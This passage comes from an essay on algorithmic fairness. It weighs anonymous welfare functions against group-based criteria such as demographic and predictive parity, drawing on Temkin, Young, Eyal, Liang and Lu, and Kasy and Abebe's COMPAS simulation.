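However, equal chances don't rule out excluding a group. The planner could toss a single coin and give all 50 places to X on heads or to Y on tails. One group is then certain to get nothing. But every applicant still has a 50% chance of a place and an expected utility of 1.5, so the welfare function ranks the coin toss equal to drawing individual names, which can avoid this exclusion.

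Equal chances do seem to matter. Temkin (2001), in *Inequality*, compares two societies with the same unequal distribution of welfare. In one, a hereditary aristocracy holds all the good positions, and in the other, everyone has an equal chance of them at birth. Temkin prefers the second society and expects many others to prefer it too, but he wants equal welfare as well as equal opportunity, because those who lose out are still worse off through no fault of their own.

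The chances have to come from a real draw. Nir Eyal (2014), in a draft of *Inequality in political philosophy and in epidemiology*, points out that if someone knew every cause of an outcome, each person's chance could be 0 or 1, and unequal chances would then be no different from unequal outcomes. If a model always selects members of X, members of Y don't have a fair chance, even if the applicants don't know how the model works.

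### Counting exclusion as a harm

Being shut out as a group may hurt people in ways that an ordinary rejection doesn't. The legal scholar Owen Fiss argued that the equal protection clause of the US Constitution should forbid practices that harm a group's status. In *Status Inequality and Social Groups* (2011), the political philosopher Iris Marion Young agrees that we have to understand this kind of harm in terms of groups. Moreau, in *A Pluralist Answer to the Question of Inequality*, treats subordination as one of three ways of failing to treat someone as an equal, any of which is enough to make discrimination wrong.

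A planner could subtract such harm from people's utilities and keep the welfare function anonymous. In the original tie, any harm to members of an excluded group makes excluding Y the worse option. But if only complete exclusion caused harm, the planner could remove the harm by giving Y a single token place.

Suppose instead that the harm to each member of the less-selected group is *h* times the difference in selection rates. Moving one place from X to Y narrows the difference by 4 percentage points, which reduces the total harm to Y's 50 members by 2*h*. If a place is worth 0.8 to members of Y, moving it also lowers the total value of the places by 0.2. At α = 0, the planner therefore gives each group 25 places if *h* is above 0.1, and all 50 to X if *h* is below 0.1.

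This repair requires group labels again, because the planner can't calculate the harm without knowing who belongs to Y. Surveying people's welfare afterwards wouldn't require labels, but the planner has to predict the harm before selecting anyone. Chen and colleagues' ranking method also no longer works, because it requires that selecting one person leave everyone else's utility unchanged.

Labels are also an imprecise guide to who is harmed. In one of Eyal's examples, people in an American town discriminate against Spanish speakers. This makes Latinos there worse off on average, but it may not harm a Brazilian who speaks Portuguese.

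### Adding a term for groups

The planner could also change the welfare function by subtracting a penalty for the gap between groups. Any such penalty would break the original tie in favour of giving each group 25 places. Kasy (2024), in *The Political Economy of AI*, explains that a welfare function may ignore people's names, but may also reflect the belief that race, gender or parental status should not determine welfare. Reflecting that belief requires group labels.

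A penalty of this kind can cause levelling down. Suppose members of Y would gain nothing from a place. At α = 0, giving all 50 places to X adds 50 to total utility. But if the penalty for the gap is more than 50, the planner will leave every place empty, even though this makes nobody better off. Counting harm to individuals instead avoids this, because the planner then leaves places empty only if people's actual losses outweigh the benefits.

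The planner can also avoid it by applying a function such as the logarithm to each group's average utility, much as Wang and Chen's two-level measure does with group scores. Excluding Y gives averages of 2 and 1, whose logarithms have a mean of 0.35. Parity gives 1.5 and 1.5, with a mean of 0.41, so the planner prefers it. But the planner never gains by lowering one group's average while leaving the other's unchanged.

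### Choosing from behind a veil of ignorance

In *Algorithmic Fairness and Social Welfare*, Liang and Lu (2024) connect this kind of measure to the "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which someone chooses a society's rules before knowing who they will be in it. If the chooser is equally likely to be any of the 100 applicants, both selections give an equal chance of a utility of 2 or 1. The chooser therefore has no reason to prefer either selection, just as an anonymous function ranks them equally.

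Liang and Lu divide the uncertainty into two stages. The chooser first learns their group and then everything else about themselves, and may dislike the first risk more than the second. If X gets all the places, learning one's group reveals whether one gets a place. With 25 places each, both groups offer the same prospects, so someone who dislikes the first risk more will choose parity.

Liang and Lu consider four of the usual group criteria: demographic parity, the strict version of equalized odds, equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. They prove that, for each criterion, a rule that maximizes accuracy under that constraint makes different choices from the person behind the veil in at least one population.

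In a version of their example, a doctor knows only which of two equally large groups a patient belongs to. In one group 80% need treatment, and in the other 20% do. If what matters to patients is getting the right decision, the person behind the veil treats everyone in the first group and nobody in the second, which is right for 80% of each. All four criteria require the same treatment rate in both groups. At any such rate, average accuracy is only 50%, and neither group does better than 80%. Allowing a limited gap between the rates still rules out the policy that the person behind the veil prefers, because its rates are 100% and 0%.

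The result is less damaging to the criteria than it may sound, because one such population is enough to prove it. The two approaches can agree in other populations, for example when most people in both groups need treatment. Liang and Lu conclude that the criteria aren't necessarily misguided but need some other justification.

The result also doesn't justify anonymity, because the person behind the veil rejects these four constraints but still cares about inequality between groups, and needs group labels to measure it. This concern is an assumption of the model, with no explanation of why anyone should be more averse to group risk than to other risks.

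### Whether groups matter in themselves

Young argued in *Equality of Whom?* (2001) that the inequalities that matter most for justice are structural, meaning that many constraints combine to limit people's freedom and material well-being because of their social positions. As Eyal recounts her argument, these constraints form a kind of birdcage. A poor student, for instance, may be formally free to apply to an elite university but still be kept out by other social forces.

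A list of individual utilities doesn't reveal such constraints, but comparing groups can. A random draw among the 100 applicants would almost never give every place to one group. If one group does get every place, something other than chance was probably at work, and an investigator should look for it.

Comparisons between countries can add to the evidence. Eyal quotes a European report which found that 25-year-old Estonian men with higher education could expect to live 17.8 years longer than those who hadn't finished secondary school. In Malta, Norway, Sweden and Italy the difference was between 3.2 and 5.2 years, which suggests that much of the Estonian gap was preventable.

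The development economist Frances Stewart made a related argument about civil conflict. She calls inequality between individuals "vertical" and inequality between groups, such as ethnic or religious communities, "horizontal", and argues that severe horizontal inequality makes violence more likely. If she is right, excluding Y could eventually harm members of X too, so a planner who cares only about individuals has a reason to avoid it.

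Not every group raises these concerns. If X and Y were people born on odd and even days, a 50–0 result would be strange but probably not unjust. The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen calls a group socially salient if people's perceived membership of it shapes their interactions across a wide range of settings. Groups defined by race or sex usually meet this test, unlike those defined by birth date. The test gives a planner a principled way to choose groups, but salience varies between societies, so somebody still has to judge it. *Young, Gilbert, and Social Groups* raises a similar difficulty for Young's own approach, objecting that her categories are arbitrary and inconsistent.

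On the other side, Temkin argues that individuals, not groups, are the proper objects of moral concern. He would support transfers from better-off white people to worse-off Black people, but oppose transfers from worse-off white people to better-off Black people unless those transfers had indirect long-term benefits. He accepts that governments may need to focus on groups when responding to discrimination.

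According to Eyal, Young also held that groups matter morally only because of how they affect individuals. So the disagreement is only over whether a gap between groups wrongs individuals in some way that comparing individuals one by one would miss.

Eyal thinks inequality between groups doesn't matter in itself. One argument that it does is that members of a disadvantaged group have unfairly poor chances in life, but not all of them do. A Black millionaire's child in the United States, for example, usually has better prospects of survival than most white children. A person's chances "as a group member" also depend on which group one picks, since the same man may have poor prospects as an Estonian man and good ones as an educated Estonian man. And some group gaps seem harmless. If rich people get more hay fever because they live in leafy neighbourhoods, few would call that unjust.

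These examples show that a group gap need not be unfair to every member, or unfair at all. They are less effective against Young's claim that a gap is often evidence of injustice. Eyal largely accepts this claim and recommends measuring gaps between groups, partly because such gaps tend to produce extreme inequality between individuals.

That tendency weakens the anonymity objection when a planner looks beyond a single decision. Suppose the same 100 people face ten contests, each starting with a utility of 1 and gaining 1 for every place they win. If X always wins, half the people end with 11 and half with 1, and the sum of logarithms is about 120. If the planner draws names at random each time, most people win between three and seven places, and the sum averages about 175. An anonymous welfare function therefore ranks persistent exclusion well below repeated fair draws.

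Alpha fairness could even correct the exclusion without labels. After X wins the first contest, another place would raise an X member's utility by half but double a Y member's, so at α = 1 all 50 places in the second contest would go to Y. But this works only if the planner knows who won the first contest, and a bank or employer rarely knows what other institutions have decided about its applicants.

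### Inequality that group comparisons miss

Group comparisons can hide inequality between individuals, as the ten-person example from Speicher and colleagues showed. If the same 25 people from each group won all ten contests, the groups would have exact parity, but the sum of logarithms would again be about 120.

Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, criticize the usual fairness measures for ignoring inequality of this kind. In one of their examples, an employer considers two equally large groups and hires everyone whose productivity is at least 1. Group A is evenly split among productivity levels 0, 1, 2 and 3, and group B between levels 1 and 2. Those hired from A have an average productivity of 2, and those from B an average of 1.5, so predictive parity fails.

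A reform then requires predictive parity, and the employer complies by no longer hiring the less productive half of B. The average is now 2 in both groups, but half of B has lost their jobs and nobody has gained one. If a person's outcome is their productivity, plus 1 if they have a job, the variance of outcomes rises from about 1.2 to 1.6, with all of the increase within B. The gap between the groups' average outcomes stays the same size but reverses direction.

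Kasy and Abebe also used the COMPAS data to simulate the effect of risk scores on jail time. Scores that predicted reoffending perfectly would have satisfied predictive parity exactly, but the gap in average jail time between Black and white defendants would have stayed at about 23 days. The range covering the middle half of all defendants would have widened from 25 days to 60. These estimates assume that scores were as good as random among defendants with the same recorded characteristics. In the lecture slides *Fairness and machine learning*, Kasy (2026) calls that assumption not credible but useful for illustration.

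These examples are a good reason not to rely on predictive parity alone, but measuring only overall inequality would not reveal that Y had been excluded. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality*, recommends studying how decisions affect welfare both across and within groups, and giving priority to a group that is worse off on average. A planner who follows this advice needs to know everyone's utility and group label.
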